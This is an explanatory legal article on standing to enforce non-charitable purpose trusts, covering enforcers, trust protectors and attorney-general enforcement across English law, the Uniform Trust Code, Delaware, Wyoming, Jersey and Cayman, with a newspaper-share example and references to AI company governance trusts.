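# Who can enforce a purpose trust: enforcers, trust protectors and standing to sue

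## What a purpose trust is, and why someone must be able to enforce it

A purpose trust is a trust for a stated aim rather than for any person. One person gives property to a trustee, who must use it to pursue the aim, such as looking after a grave or holding a company to its mission. Lawyers use these trusts in finance, for instance to hold collateral for a large project, and in estate planning, to keep a family business going. A few companies also use them in their governance. A Delaware purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elected most of the board of the AI company Anthropic. Purpose trusts have long had the problem that a trustee who neglects the aim wrongs no particular person, so there may be nobody with the right to sue.

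### How an ordinary trust works

The settlor is the person or company that creates a trust and sets its terms. The trustee holds the property and must use it as those terms require. The beneficiary is the person for whose benefit the trustee holds it. *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement* (Gillen, 2016) gives the example of a parent whose will leaves money for a trustee to invest, with the income to support two young children, Nancy and Dave.

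To outsiders, the trustee looks like an owner. The bank takes his instructions, and investments are held in his name. But he owes the children a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to use those powers loyally and carefully for them and not for himself, and they can take him to court if he breaks it. While they are too young to sue, a public official such as a public guardian can sue for them. Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. A beneficiary has it automatically, and a trustee who knows this has a reason to carry out his duty even if no one ever sues.

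Suppose the founder of a newspaper company creates one special share, which pays no dividend but carries the right to elect most of the directors. She transfers it to two trustees to hold for her son and daughter. If the trustees sell the share to a friend for less than it is worth, the son and daughter can sue, and a court can order the trustees to compensate the trust for the loss.

Suppose instead that the founder has no children and directs the trustees to use the share to keep the newspaper independent of political parties and other businesses. If the trustees sell the share to a friend, or keep it but never vote, they have plainly broken the terms. But a purpose "cannot sue", as the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some overseas jurisdictions, said in *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales* (1959).

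### The rule in Morice v Bishop of Durham

English judges responded to this problem early on by refusing to recognise such trusts at all. The leading case is Morice v Bishop of Durham, which the Court of Chancery decided in 1804 and again, on appeal, in 1805. Ann Cracherode had left the residue of her estate, about £30,000, to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he chose. Her cousins challenged the gift. Benevolence and liberality include much that is not legally charitable, so the gift could not be a charitable trust. Sir William Grant, the judge at first instance, held that it could not be any other kind of trust either, because "there must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance", and this gift had no such person. The money went to the next of kin.

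Grant reasoned that a trust is an obligation, and that an obligation means something only if a court can control how the trustee carries it out. Without that control, the trustee can do as he likes with the property, and such a power "would be ownership, and not trust". Since the settlor never meant to make the trustee the owner, the property must go back to whoever would have had it without the trust. Lord Eldon, who heard the appeal, said that control requires the court to be able to review what the trustee has done, correct it, and carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies. The ITPA, an association of international tax planners, explains that trustees for a private purpose could otherwise keep the property for themselves, since no one would have standing to object. The two newspaper trustees, for example, could sell the share and split the proceeds.

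Morice is at least as much about vagueness as about the lack of a plaintiff. Eldon decided it on the ground that the purposes were too indefinite. Even if someone had been willing to sue, it is hard to see how a court could have decided whether the bishop's spending was benevolent enough. Later judges treated the two defects as separate, and Grant's sentence became the basis of the beneficiary principle, under which a trust that is not charitable needs a person for whose benefit it exists.

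The closest precedent for the newspaper example is Re Astor's Settlement Trusts (1952), which concerned a settlement of shares in The Observer Limited, a newspaper company. Heape (2008) recounts in *Non Charitable Purpose Trusts in the Channel Islands* that the trustees were to apply the income to several aims, including better understanding between nations and "the preservation of the independence and integrity of newspapers". Mr Justice Roxburgh held the trusts invalid for both defects, because nobody could enforce them and their aims were uncertain. An English founder who tried the same thing today should expect the same result. According to Brown and Iwobi, in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* (2025), English law still follows the beneficiary principle strictly, and the official project that might have led to reform is on hold.

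### Half-enforceable trusts

The rule always had exceptions. Gillen describes how English judges in the nineteenth century upheld trusts to maintain a grave, to put up a monument at one, and to feed and shelter particular animals. Counsel in Re Astor argued from these cases that there was no general rule against purpose trusts, but Roxburgh rejected the argument and treated the exceptions as a closed list.

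Under these exceptions, a trustee with money for a monument could lawfully build it, and the heirs could not claim the money back on the ground that the trust was void. But if the trustee did nothing, no one could make him start. In legal terms, he had a power to carry out the purpose but no duty to do so. Several Canadian provinces have put this compromise into statute, so a gift for a specific non-charitable purpose takes effect as a power for up to twenty-one years.

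Some settlors found a partial remedy by naming a person to take whatever was left after a fixed period. In Re Thompson (1934), the purpose was to further fox-hunting, and the remainder was to go to a Cambridge college. The court upheld the trust, partly because the college could sue if the trustee misapplied the funds. Gillen reports the criticism that this is only "negative enforcement". The college had good reason to object if the trustee spent the money on something other than fox-hunting, but none if he spent nothing, because any unspent money would eventually go to the college.

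The same thing would happen with the newspaper share. Suppose the founder provides that the share passes to her niece after twenty years. The niece will go to court if the trustees try to sell it, but she loses nothing if they never vote it and let the company's managers sell the newspaper's editorial line to a political party. A settlor who wants a purpose carried out needs protection against idle trustees as well as dishonest ones, and a person who is merely waiting for the property protects only against dishonesty.

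Judges also avoided the rule where a purpose obviously served particular people. In Re Denley's Trusts (1968), the trustees held land as a sports ground for a company's employees. Mr Justice Goff upheld the trust because the employees could enforce it. English and Australian courts have since read the case narrowly, as one about a trust for people that was worded as a trust for a purpose. In Keewatin Tribal Council v City of Thompson (1989), a Manitoba case, Mr Justice Jewers read it more broadly, writing that "the real question is one of enforceability and nothing else". The remark supports the view that the only objection to purpose trusts was the lack of a plaintiff. It carries less authority than its wording suggests, because the dispute was about an exemption from municipal tax and nobody was asking to enforce a trust.

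### Supplying the missing plaintiff

Charitable trusts don't have this problem because a public official, usually the attorney general, can sue to enforce them. Modern statutes solve it for other purpose trusts by letting someone act in the beneficiary's place. The Uniform Trust Code (UTC) is a model statute that most US states have enacted, often with changes. In comments published with the code by the Kansas Judicial Council, its drafters explain that non-charitable purpose trusts used to be unenforceable because nobody had authority to enforce them, and that the code was meant to "close this gap". The settlor can name an enforcer, a person with authority to enforce the trust, and if the settlor names nobody, a court can appoint one.

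To be effective, an enforcer needs information as well as standing to sue. Someone who cannot find out whether the trustees voted the newspaper share is poorly placed to sue them over it. Scotland's *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* provides for a fuller substitute for a beneficiary, called a "supervisor". The supervisor would have a beneficiary's rights to bring an action, to learn the terms of the trust, to receive information about its administration, and to inspect and copy its documents, unless the settlor provides otherwise. The official text still marks these provisions as not in force.

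Appointing an enforcer does not make a vague purpose clearer. The ITPA notes that most places that have legalised purpose trusts still require a purpose certain enough for a court to control, though the Cayman Islands is an exception. If the founder writes only that the newspaper must stay "independent", her enforcer will have to argue about what the word means. If she writes that no political party, and no person who holds office in one, may own more than a tenth of the company, a judge can tell whether the trustees have failed.

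Another objection concerns ownership more than enforcement. Brown and Iwobi discuss the legal scholar Alexandra Braun's fear that purpose trusts create a "beneficial vacuum", a fund that no beneficiary owns and that neither the settlor's nor the trustee's creditors can reach. They think the Scottish scheme partly answers this criticism, since a court could redirect the property if the purpose became impossible, unlawful or inappropriate. The ITPA observes that English law already allows trusts in which nobody yet owns the benefit, as when a trustee may choose among many possible recipients, any of whom can sue. Braun's worry is serious for a large fortune, but less so for a single voting share that pays no dividend.

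### Two lawsuits that people confuse

Suppose a party donor offers to buy the newspaper, and the directors are inclined to accept. The trustees could use their share to replace the directors, but they do nothing because one trustee is an old friend of the donor. The trustees have neglected the trust's purpose, so the claim is against them for breach of trust. Only someone with standing under trust law can bring it, and in a purpose trust that will normally be the enforcer.

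Suppose instead that the trustees do their job and vote the share to elect new directors, but the company refuses to seat them. The trustees can then sue the company as holders of the share, with rights that come from company law, the company's charter and any contract they have with it. The lack of a beneficiary doesn't affect this claim, because the court can order performance in favour of the trustees as the shareholder whose votes the company ignored.

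A founder can easily prepare for one of these suits and forget the other. She may spend months with her lawyers on the rights of the special share, so that no board can dilute or bypass it. That work gives the trustees strong rights against the company, but it doesn't give anyone power over the trustees. A purpose trust puts the suit against the trustees in doubt, and the law on enforcers exists to make that suit possible.

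If the company ignores the share and the trustees let the matter drop, their failure to sue the company may be a breach of trust, and the enforcer can then ask a court to make them act. The governing law determines whether an enforcer may sue the company directly. The Scottish Act would give a supervisor the same remedies against "a third party" as a beneficiary would have after a breach of trust, but the law elsewhere may not.

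### Enforcers and trust protectors

An enforcer makes sure the trustee of a purpose trust carries out its purpose, going to court as a last resort. A trust protector is a person other than the trustee who holds powers over the trust, such as the power to remove trustees or veto some of their decisions, and who can use those powers without going to court. Protectors are also common in family trusts, which don't need an enforcer because the beneficiaries can sue. *Guardian or Governor?* (2026), a note on protectors by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, traces their rise to offshore trusts. Settlors of these trusts usually had to appoint a local trust company that might barely know the family, and they wanted someone to oversee it.

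In the newspaper example, a protector with a veto over any sale of the share can stop the trustees from selling it to their friend, faster and more cheaply than any lawsuit could. But if the trustees simply fail to vote, she has nothing to veto, and would need a power to remove them or standing to sue. An enforcer can ask a court to order the trustees to vote, but he cannot block a sale or dismiss a trustee on his own authority unless the trust's terms give him that power.

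A person's title does not reliably show what they can do under a trust. In March 2026 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council (2026) decided a dispute over a group of Bermuda family trusts whose protectors had refused to approve the trustees' plan for dividing assets worth billions. According to Mishcon de Reya, the judges rejected the idea that "protector" has a settled legal meaning, as "trustee" does. A protector's powers depend on the trust's terms and on any limits that those terms or the general law impose.

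Statutes often treat protectors and enforcers separately. The Delaware Code, for example, lists them as different kinds of fiduciary, each under its own section. But one person may be both. Wyoming's statute, in FindLaw's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* (2024), includes trust protectors among those who may enforce a purpose trust. New Hampshire's statute, in Counsel Stack's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*, allows both protectors and trustees to enforce one.

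Appointing one person as both protector and enforcer saves the cost of a second appointment and gives that person both the veto and the right to sue. But if the protector of the newspaper trust approves a sale that turns out to go against the trust's purpose, the person who should be challenging the sale in court is the one who approved it.

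## Finding the governing law and whom it lets sue

The founder of the newspaper company can name an enforcer in her trust document, but the appointment takes effect only if the law governing the trust recognises it. Under English law it would probably have no effect, because the trust itself would be void. In Delaware the same clause would create an office that a court could fill if it became vacant. Anyone assessing a purpose trust should therefore start with the governing-law clause, which is usually near the end of the document.

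Under section 107 of the UTC, a court applies the law named in the trust document, unless that choice violates a strong public policy of the place most closely connected with the dispute. If the document names no law, the court applies the law of that place. A founder who lives in a state hostile to purpose trusts can choose Delaware law, but a court may reject that choice if her trustees and company are all in her home state. The choice is much harder to attack if she appoints a Delaware trustee and the trust is run from Delaware.

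The choice of law does not determine which court will hear a claim. Under section 202 of the code, in the version the Kansas Judicial Council published, anyone who becomes a trustee submits, on any matter involving the trust, to the courts of the state where the trust has its principal place of administration, which is roughly where the trustees do the trust's work. If a trust is run from Ohio under Delaware law, an Ohio judge may have to apply the Delaware statute.

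### The enforcer under the Uniform Trust Code

Section 409 of the UTC lets a settlor create a trust for a non-charitable purpose without any beneficiary, and even leave the trustee to select the purpose. A person appointed in the trust's terms may enforce it or, if the terms appoint no one, a person appointed by the court may do so. The Massachusetts General Court's *Non-charitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* and Maine's version of section 409 keep this wording almost unchanged.

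The code's wording has gaps that a founder should fill in her own trust document. The court may appoint an enforcer "if no person is so appointed" in the terms of the trust. If the founder names her lawyer and the lawyer dies ten years later, a literal reading wouldn't let the court appoint a replacement, because the terms did appoint someone. A judge would probably appoint one anyway, since the code preserves the courts' traditional powers over trusts, but naming two or three successors in the document avoids the argument.

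Section 409 also has no rule about who may ask the court to appoint an enforcer. The neighbouring section on trusts for animals allows anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare to ask. For other purposes, a petitioner has to rely on section 201, under which a court may intervene when "an interested person" invokes its jurisdiction. A reporter at the newspaper who wants an enforcer appointed would first have to persuade the judge that she is such a person. A judge will not ordinarily discover the problem unprompted, because courts do not continuously supervise trusts under the code unless ordered to, and the drafters expected courts to confine themselves to the matters people bring before them.

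Finally, section 409 gives the enforcer a right to sue but no express duty to do so. An enforcer who watches the trustees neglect the share for five years without suing has not clearly broken any rule in that section.

### What a qualified beneficiary's rights add

Section 409 itself gives the enforcer standing and very little else. Section 110 of the code adds that a person appointed to enforce a purpose trust has the rights of a "qualified beneficiary". In an ordinary trust, the qualified beneficiaries are those who receive or may receive distributions now, and those who would be next in line if the present interests or the trust itself ended. Many of the code's rules on notice and consent apply only to qualified beneficiaries, and section 110 extends these rules to the enforcer even though she has no claim on the property.

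Much of what she gains is information. The trustees must send her an annual report on the trust's property, receipts and payments, including their own pay. They must also tell her when a trustee resigns and when they propose to divide the trust or combine it with another. She can ask for a copy of the trust document and for information reasonably related to the trust's administration. In the newspaper trust, this right to ask is more useful than the annual report, because a share that pays no dividend produces almost no receipts or payments. The accounts would look the same whether the trustees voted at every meeting or never attended one, so the enforcer has to ask how they voted and whether anyone offered to buy the share.

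The enforcer can also stop trustees from moving the trust to a place whose courts they expect to be friendlier. Under section 108, trustees must give at least sixty days' notice before moving the trust's principal place of administration, and they lose the authority to move it if a qualified beneficiary objects in time. Even if the move goes ahead, the courts of the old state do not necessarily lose their power over events that happened before it, according to the comments to the code.

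When a trusteeship falls vacant and the trust document names no successor, the qualified beneficiaries can choose one by unanimous agreement. In a trust with one enforcer and no beneficiaries, only the enforcer's agreement seems to be required. The enforcer can also ask a court to remove a trustee, for instance for a serious breach of trust or a persistent failure to administer the trust effectively. *Who is a Qualified Trust Beneficiary and Why Does It Matter?* (2020), by the Michigan trust company Greenleaf Trust, lists annual accounts and standing to challenge the trustee's decisions in court as two benefits of being a qualified beneficiary under that state's law.

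A settlor could take most of this away, because the UTC is mainly a set of default rules and the trust's terms prevail except on the points listed in section 105. According to the drafters' comments, a settlor may dispense with annual reports and with the duty to provide a copy of the whole document. She may not dispense with the duty to answer a request for information reasonably related to the administration, or with the trustee's duty to act in good faith and in accordance with the trust's purposes. Part of the protection for information covers only qualified beneficiaries who have reached twenty-five, which is an odd test for an enforcer that is a company or a foundation. State legislatures have often altered these minimum rights, so a founder who wants her enforcer to see the trustees' voting record should write that into the document rather than depend on section 110.

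A reader checking a particular state needs its versions of both sections. The Maine Legislature gives the enforcer a qualified beneficiary's rights in a separate subsection. Wyoming does the same in *Others treated as qualified beneficiaries* (FindLaw). Oregon's section, *Other persons treated as qualified beneficiaries* (PocketLaw), extends those rights to the enforcer of a "stewardship trust", a special form for holding a business.

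### Time limits and surplus property

States differ most over how long a purpose trust stays enforceable. The model text puts its twenty-one-year limit in brackets so that each legislature can choose its own figure. Pennsylvania keeps the twenty-one years, while Arizona allows ninety. Massachusetts and Maine left the limit out of section 409, but a settlor there still has to check whether some other rule of state law limits the trust's life. The Wyoming statute, as published by FindLaw, settles that question by providing that no common-law rule limiting the duration of purpose trusts is in force in the state.

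If the founder had created her trust in 2026, her enforcer could sue until 2047 in Pennsylvania and until 2116 in Arizona. These limits apply to enforcement, and neither statute provides in the same sentence that the trust then ends. The trustee might go on voting the share as the founder wished, but the enforcer would have no remedy if the trustee stopped. Twenty-one years is long enough for someone's children to care for a grave, but it poorly suits a company that the founder hopes will outlive her. Pennsylvania's limit alone would be a good reason to choose another jurisdiction's law.

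The other rule that troubles business owners concerns surplus. Under section 409, the trustees may apply the property only to its intended use, except to the extent that a court finds the trust has more than the purpose requires. The surplus goes to the settlor, or to her successors if she has died, unless the trust's terms name another recipient. The settlor can therefore decide who receives a surplus, but the section gives her no express power to stop a court from finding one.

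This is sensible for a small fund, such as one for feeding a cat, because its purpose needs little money. For a company, it gives the founder's heirs a reason to argue in court that the newspaper could stay independent with far less in the trust. They have more to gain if the founder transferred the whole company than if the trust holds only a single voting share with no right to dividends. The Oregon State Bar (2025) reproduces a legislative report on this difficulty. The report identifies restrictions in section 409 as a problem for businesses that want to use "steward-ownership", a structure in which the people who make business decisions do not profit directly from them. Oregon responded with the separate stewardship trust.

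### Who may enforce in Wyoming

In Wyoming, trust protectors, trust advisors and anyone appointed by the trust's terms can enforce a purpose trust. A trust advisor is someone other than the trustee who has authority over particular decisions, such as investments. If the founder names a protector but no enforcer, the protector still has standing to sue. If nobody holds an appointment, the court may appoint someone.

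That person may get less information than a properly appointed enforcer. Wyoming gives a qualified beneficiary's rights to "a person appointed to enforce" the trust. A protector who may sue only because the statute lists protectors arguably was never appointed to enforce it, and the trustees could refuse her requests for information on that ground. A court might well reject this technical argument, but the founder can prevent it by adding a sentence that also appoints the protector as enforcer.

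South Dakota, Delaware, New Hampshire and Wyoming are common choices for long-lived purpose trusts. They accept a broader range of purposes than most states and do not impose the twenty-one-year limit. Their enforcement rules matter as much to a settlor's choice as their rules on duration and tax, though advisers tend to give enforcement less attention. New Hampshire, for example, lets trustees enforce a purpose trust, which helps when one trustee objects to another's conduct but not when a sole trustee is at fault.

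### Delaware's section 3556

Delaware never enacted the UTC. Its rule for purpose trusts is in section 3556 of the Delaware Code's *Decedents’ Estates and Fiduciary Relations*. The Delaware General Assembly rewrote that section in August 2025 through *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*. The Act applies "to trusts whenever created", so the new rules also govern a trust created in 2010. Articles and precedents from before the change need checking against the current text.

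A Delaware purpose trust is valid if it has a declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". The section contains no separate test of certainty, though an enforcer seeking an order must still show a judge what the trustees failed to do. The statute now calls the person appointed by the terms to enforce the trust an "enforcer". If the terms name nobody, or if the last enforcer is no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's trust and company disputes, may appoint one. The court can therefore replace the lawyer who dies in office, a case that the UTC's wording leaves uncertain.

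Delaware also lets a person with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" petition the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The editor of the founder's newspaper would have a good argument that she qualifies, because the trust exists to protect her work from outside control. A subscriber who simply values a free press would probably not qualify. The petition only puts an enforcer in office, and the enforcer, not the petitioner, then sues the trustees.

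A settlor can change these rules. Since 2025 the right to petition applies "except as otherwise provided" in the trust document. The document may also give the enforcer "or some other person" exclusive standing to enforce the trust. According to the *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a note by the Delaware law firm Morris Nichols, this lets drafters specify clearly who may sue. It may be a smaller change than it appears, because another section of the code already let settlors vary most of the general law of trusts, and a well-advised settlor could have tried something similar.

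Exclusive standing can protect trustees from lawsuits meant to harass them. A political party that dislikes a newspaper's coverage, for example, might claim a special interest in the paper's independence as a pretext for suing its trustees. If one enforcer holds the only right to sue, the party has no standing. But holding the trustees to account then depends on that enforcer's diligence. Section 3556 doesn't require the enforcer to be independent of the trustees, so a settlor could choose an old friend of theirs.

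The risk is greatest if the document also removes the right to petition. Suppose the founder gives her lawyer exclusive standing, bars all petitions, and dies. Some years later the lawyer loses interest. The Court of Chancery could still appoint a new enforcer under its statutory power, but it is unclear who could ask it to. A founder can avoid this problem and keep the protection against hostile petitioners by having exclusive standing lapse whenever the enforcer's office is empty.

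Unless the trust document provides otherwise, a person does not become a beneficiary "solely because" the trust paid her to further its purpose, so the payment alone does not let her enforce the trust. If the newspaper trust had funds and gave a reporter a grant, the grant alone would not entitle her to demand accounts or sue over the share. Morris Nichols presents this as a benefit to settlors, who can now make such payments without giving the recipients standing to interfere. But the rule also denies standing to people who might notice that the trustees are idle.

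### The enforcer's consent and the empty office

The 2025 Act also gave enforcers a part in decisions about a trust made without going to court. Delaware allows those concerned in a trust to settle questions about it by agreement and to modify its terms by written consent. Both procedures normally require the beneficiaries to take part. For a purpose trust, the Act instead requires any serving enforcers to take part. Every serving enforcer must agree, or not object in writing, before the others can modify the trust. These rules apply unless the trust document provides otherwise.

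The parties can use the modification procedure to change the purpose itself. Section 3541, in the Delaware Code's *Trusts* chapter, generally forbids anyone to alter or eliminate a trust's purpose but makes an exception for modification by consent. While the founder's enforcer is in office, nobody can use that procedure to weaken the commitment to independence without her consent. If the office is empty, the remaining parties can weaken it without anyone there to represent the purpose. A vacancy in Delaware therefore makes the purpose easier to change as well as harder to enforce, and the trustees may be the people who want the change.

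A second reform, which the governor signed in July 2026, seems at first to solve the problem of vacant offices. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) explains that a new section 3327A covers vacancies among enforcers as well as trustees when the trust document offers no effective way to fill them. If someone with the power to fill a required office does nothing for sixty days after learning of the vacancy, the law treats that person as having declined. The trust's current and presumptive future beneficiaries may then name a successor by unanimous consent.

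But a pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries to consent, so the new section would not help the founder's trust if it holds the share only for independence. If her document instead passes the share to her niece after twenty years, the niece may count as a future beneficiary and could choose the enforcer by herself. She has little reason to pick someone who will make the trustees use the share. Settlors who name a person to take the property when the trust ends should also name the enforcer.

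Under the 2026 Act, two people who hold the same office must now act unanimously unless the document provides otherwise, while three or more can act by majority. If the founder names her lawyer and her former editor as joint enforcers, either can block a lawsuit by withholding agreement.

Delaware's section 3556 has no counterpart to section 110 of the UTC. An enforcer has standing and a part in modifications, but the section lists no right to accounts, notice or documents. She may be able to get them from a court once she has sued, but she would first need to know enough to frame a claim. For a trust that holds one share, nearly everything worth knowing is in the trustees' records. A Delaware trust document should therefore set out what the trustees must send the enforcer, and when.

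The settlor can also weaken the claim against the trustees. The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* allow the trust document to reduce a trustee's duties and liability, but not to excuse "wilful misconduct". The code defines this as intentional wrongdoing (malice, fraud or the pursuit of an unconscionable advantage) and expressly excludes negligence and recklessness. Trustees who sell the share cheaply to a friend for a secret payment therefore remain liable under any document, though a document that limits liability enough may protect them if they merely neglect to vote. A reader who has found the enforcer clause also needs to check the clause on the trustees' liability to judge how far the trust can be enforced.

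### How far Delaware treats charitable and private purposes alike

Delaware went further than most states in putting charitable and non-charitable purposes under the same rules. The Act that first enacted section 3556 also brought non-charitable purpose trusts within provisions that govern charitable trusts. A settlor may sue to enforce either kind of trust and may designate others to enforce it, including people not yet born. A court may change the purpose of either kind only if the purpose has become unlawful or the trust no longer serves any purpose.

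Cy pres, a doctrine courts developed for charities, allows a judge to redirect property to a purpose close to the original when the original fails. Delaware's section 3541 extends it to private purposes. If a new law made it illegal for a trust to control a newspaper, the Court of Chancery would have to apply the property in a manner consistent with what the founder had wanted, unless her document provided otherwise. The trust would not end, and the share would not go back to her family. Section 3556 also has no rule that returns surplus property to the settlor. Her heirs therefore have less to gain by attacking a Delaware trust than a Massachusetts one.

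The equal treatment does not extend to enforcement by the state, so someone else has to bring any suit to enforce a private purpose trust. For example, when a trustee wants to end a trust that has become too small to be worth running, Delaware law entitles the attorney general to notice only if the trust is charitable.

Delaware also has no twenty-one-year limit. Under Title 25 of the Delaware Code, the common-law rules on how long a trust may last do not invalidate interests held in trust. This protection is broader for personal property, which includes shares, than for land. The founder's enforcer would have successors for as long as they continued to be appointed under the trust document or by the court.

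### When no statute applies

If a state has no such statute, or the trust does not meet the statute's conditions, an American court is likely to turn to section 47 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, writes the Restatements to summarise the common law. The Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often follow them.

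Section 47 avoids the harsh result in Morice without creating an enforceable trust. If someone transfers property for a specific non-charitable purpose with no beneficiary, the holder has a power to apply it to that purpose for a reasonable period, normally no more than twenty-one years. He has no duty to use the power, just as the English trustee has no duty to spend the money on a monument. If he does not use it, he holds the property for the settlor or her successors.

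The difference from Delaware law may never matter if the trustee is honest. He can vote the newspaper share at every meeting for two decades, and the founder's heirs cannot stop him as long as he keeps to the purpose. They can sue if he tries to sell the share for his own profit. But like the college in Re Thompson, they have nothing to gain from complaining that he is idle, so a founder who relies on section 47 has to trust him to carry out the purpose.

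### Jersey and Cayman

Some offshore jurisdictions make an enforcer compulsory. Under the Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984, a trust for a non-charitable purpose is valid only if its terms provide for an enforcer and for a new one whenever there is none. The enforcer has a duty to enforce the trust and cannot also be its trustee, and the trustees must take steps to fill a vacancy. The Cayman regime dates from a statute that ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* calls the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law 1997. It gives standing only to the enforcer, even where the trust also benefits named people, and requires the trustees to go to court if nobody is able and willing to serve. Trustees in Jersey and Cayman are therefore in breach if they leave the office empty, although without an enforcer there may be nobody in a position to complain, whereas in Massachusetts a vacancy can last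 until an outsider notices it and persuades a judge to act. A founder who forgets the enforcer clause in Jersey has no valid purpose trust, but an American court could appoint someone. Bermuda gave its attorney general a role when no one else will act.

| Jurisdiction | Who may enforce | What happens when the office is empty |
|---|---|---|
| UTC model | The person the terms appoint, for up to 21 years | The court may appoint someone; section 409 has no rule on who may ask |
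| Massachusetts and Maine | The person the terms appoint, with no time limit in the section | As in the UTC model |
| Pennsylvania | The person the terms appoint, for up to 21 years | As in the UTC model |
| Arizona | The person the terms appoint, for up to 90 years | As in the UTC model |
| Wyoming | A trust advisor, a trust protector or the person the terms appoint | The court may appoint someone |
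| Delaware | The enforcer the terms appoint, and the settlor; the terms may give one person exclusive standing | The Court of Chancery may appoint an enforcer; a person with a special interest may petition unless the terms provide otherwise |
| No statute (Restatement § 47) | Nobody can compel the holder to act; the settlor's successors can stop misuse | There is no office to fill |
| Jersey | The enforcer, who cannot be a trustee | The trustees must take steps to secure a new one |
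| Cayman | The enforcer alone | The trustees must apply to the court |

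## Checking whether the attorney general can act

If the enforcer of a purpose trust dies or loses interest, years may pass before anyone notices that the trustees are doing nothing. A charitable trust always has at least one possible plaintiff, because the attorney general, a state's chief law officer, can sue to enforce it. Whether the attorney general can act on a particular trust depends on whether its purpose is legally charitable. Calling the trust charitable in the trust document does not settle that question.

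### Why a public official enforces charitable trusts

A charitable trust has no ordinary beneficiary either. If someone leaves money for medical research, nobody can name the patients who will one day benefit. The law therefore treats the public as the beneficiary and the attorney general as its representative. In *State ex rel. Nixon v. Hutcherson* (2003), the Missouri Supreme Court gave another reason for relying on one official. The people a charity might help are a large and changing group, and if any of them could sue, the trustees would often face unreasonable lawsuits.

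The attorney general's power to act is spread over several statutes. Section 110 of the Uniform Trust Code (UTC) gives the attorney general the rights of a qualified beneficiary in any charitable trust run mainly from the state, including the right to ask the trustees for information. Section 405 of the UTC provides that the settlor, "among others", may sue to enforce a charitable trust. The Vermont legislature replaced that vague phrase with a list in its statute *Charitable purposes; enforcement*, which allows a suit by the settlor, the attorney general, a co-trustee, or a person with a special interest in the trust. Maine kept the model wording, so its courts look to a separate statute on the attorney general's duties.

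California's law is the broadest, because its attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state even when the charity is a corporation formed elsewhere. A charity formed in Delaware and run from San Francisco can therefore answer to two attorneys general.

All these powers normally apply only to charitable trusts. Section 110 covers the enforcer of a non-charitable purpose trust and the attorney general in separate subsections, and the attorney general's subsection covers only charities. The usual justification is that the public loses nothing when a trustee neglects a private aim. If a trustee fails to feed a cat whose owner has died, for example, taxpayers have no obvious reason to pay for the lawsuit. The argument is weaker for a trust that controls a newspaper or an AI company, since many people outside the trust may depend on what its trustees do.

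### Is the purpose charitable?

Vermont's list of charitable purposes includes the relief of poverty, the advancement of education, scientific and governmental aims, and any other purpose whose achievement is "beneficial to the community". The Restatement (Third) of Trusts has a similar list in section 28. According to its comments, which a federal judge quoted in *Musk v. Altman* (2026), no fixed standard determines which purposes qualify, because a community's interests vary with time and place.

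A trust whose whole purpose is to "develop AI safely for humanity's benefit" could well be charitable, because research is an accepted charitable purpose and the benefit is meant for everyone. A judge would hesitate to enforce "humanity's benefit" as a private purpose because it is so vague, but charity law tolerates broad aims. In Vermont, for instance, a court can choose the particular charitable purpose if the trust's terms neither indicate one nor authorise the trustee to choose.

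OpenAI is the nearest precedent. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It obtained federal tax exemption as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervised it as one. This is good evidence of how officials see such a purpose, but it is not a court ruling. In the Musk case, OpenAI's lawyers disputed whether Musk had attached a specific purpose to his gifts, but they did not argue that developing AI for the public falls outside charity.

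Now suppose the purpose is to "develop AI safely for humanity's benefit and secure the company's long-term commercial success". If the company succeeds, its stockholders grow richer. Under section 376 of the older Restatement (Second), a trust is not charitable if its property or income is to go to a private use. Trustees who may choose between the public and the stockholders do not hold the property for the public alone. The Bishop of Durham's gift had a similar problem, since he could have spent the money on generous acts that were not charitable.

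Profit alone does not defeat charitable status. OpenAI's nonprofit controls a company with private investors and is still a charity. Its founding documents provided that it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person", and the business was supposed to be a means to the mission. The most useful term to check in a trust document is the one governing conflicts between profit and the public benefit. A court can treat the business as a means to the charitable purpose if the trustees must always put the public first, but the trust probably isn't charitable if they may pursue stockholders' returns as an end in itself.

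Even a charity that passes this test can risk its tax exemption as the business grows. Its activities may bring gains to private persons, which tax lawyers call private benefit, and it can lose the exemption if those gains are too large. In 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, its largest investor. According to the evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, one aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control to "mitigate private benefit risk".

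A trust that holds only a voting share is harder to classify. The share pays no dividend, so no income goes to a private use, and an attorney general could argue that the trust's only property serves the public. The trustees could reply that their votes elect the directors of a business that exists partly to make money for its stockholders. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome would probably depend on the wording of the purpose clause.

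### When the document calls the trust non-charitable

A founder who writes "this is a non-charitable trust" cannot be sure of keeping the attorney general out. The UTC defines a charitable trust as a trust, "or portion of a trust, created for a charitable purpose". CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of a law casebook, reprints a Missouri decision that quotes this definition from the state's version of the code. The definition depends on the trust's purpose and does not mention its label, so a court could hold that all or part of a trust is charitable despite what the founder called it.

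After such a ruling, the attorney general could sue the trustees and demand information from them, even if the trust document gave a private enforcer the only right to sue. A twenty-one-year limit on non-charitable purpose trusts would no longer apply, so an enforcer worried about that limit might welcome the ruling. The founder's heirs might oppose it because they would lose their claim to any surplus under section 409.

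The label is still evidence of what the founder intended. Under California law, a charitable trust requires, among other things, a charitable purpose and a proper sign that the settlor intended to create a trust. A founder who rejected charitable status, appointed a private enforcer and never sought a tax exemption has given a judge some reason to think she wanted her trustees to serve private interests too. This evidence could decide the case if the purpose clause is ambiguous, but it should matter much less if every stated aim is plainly public.

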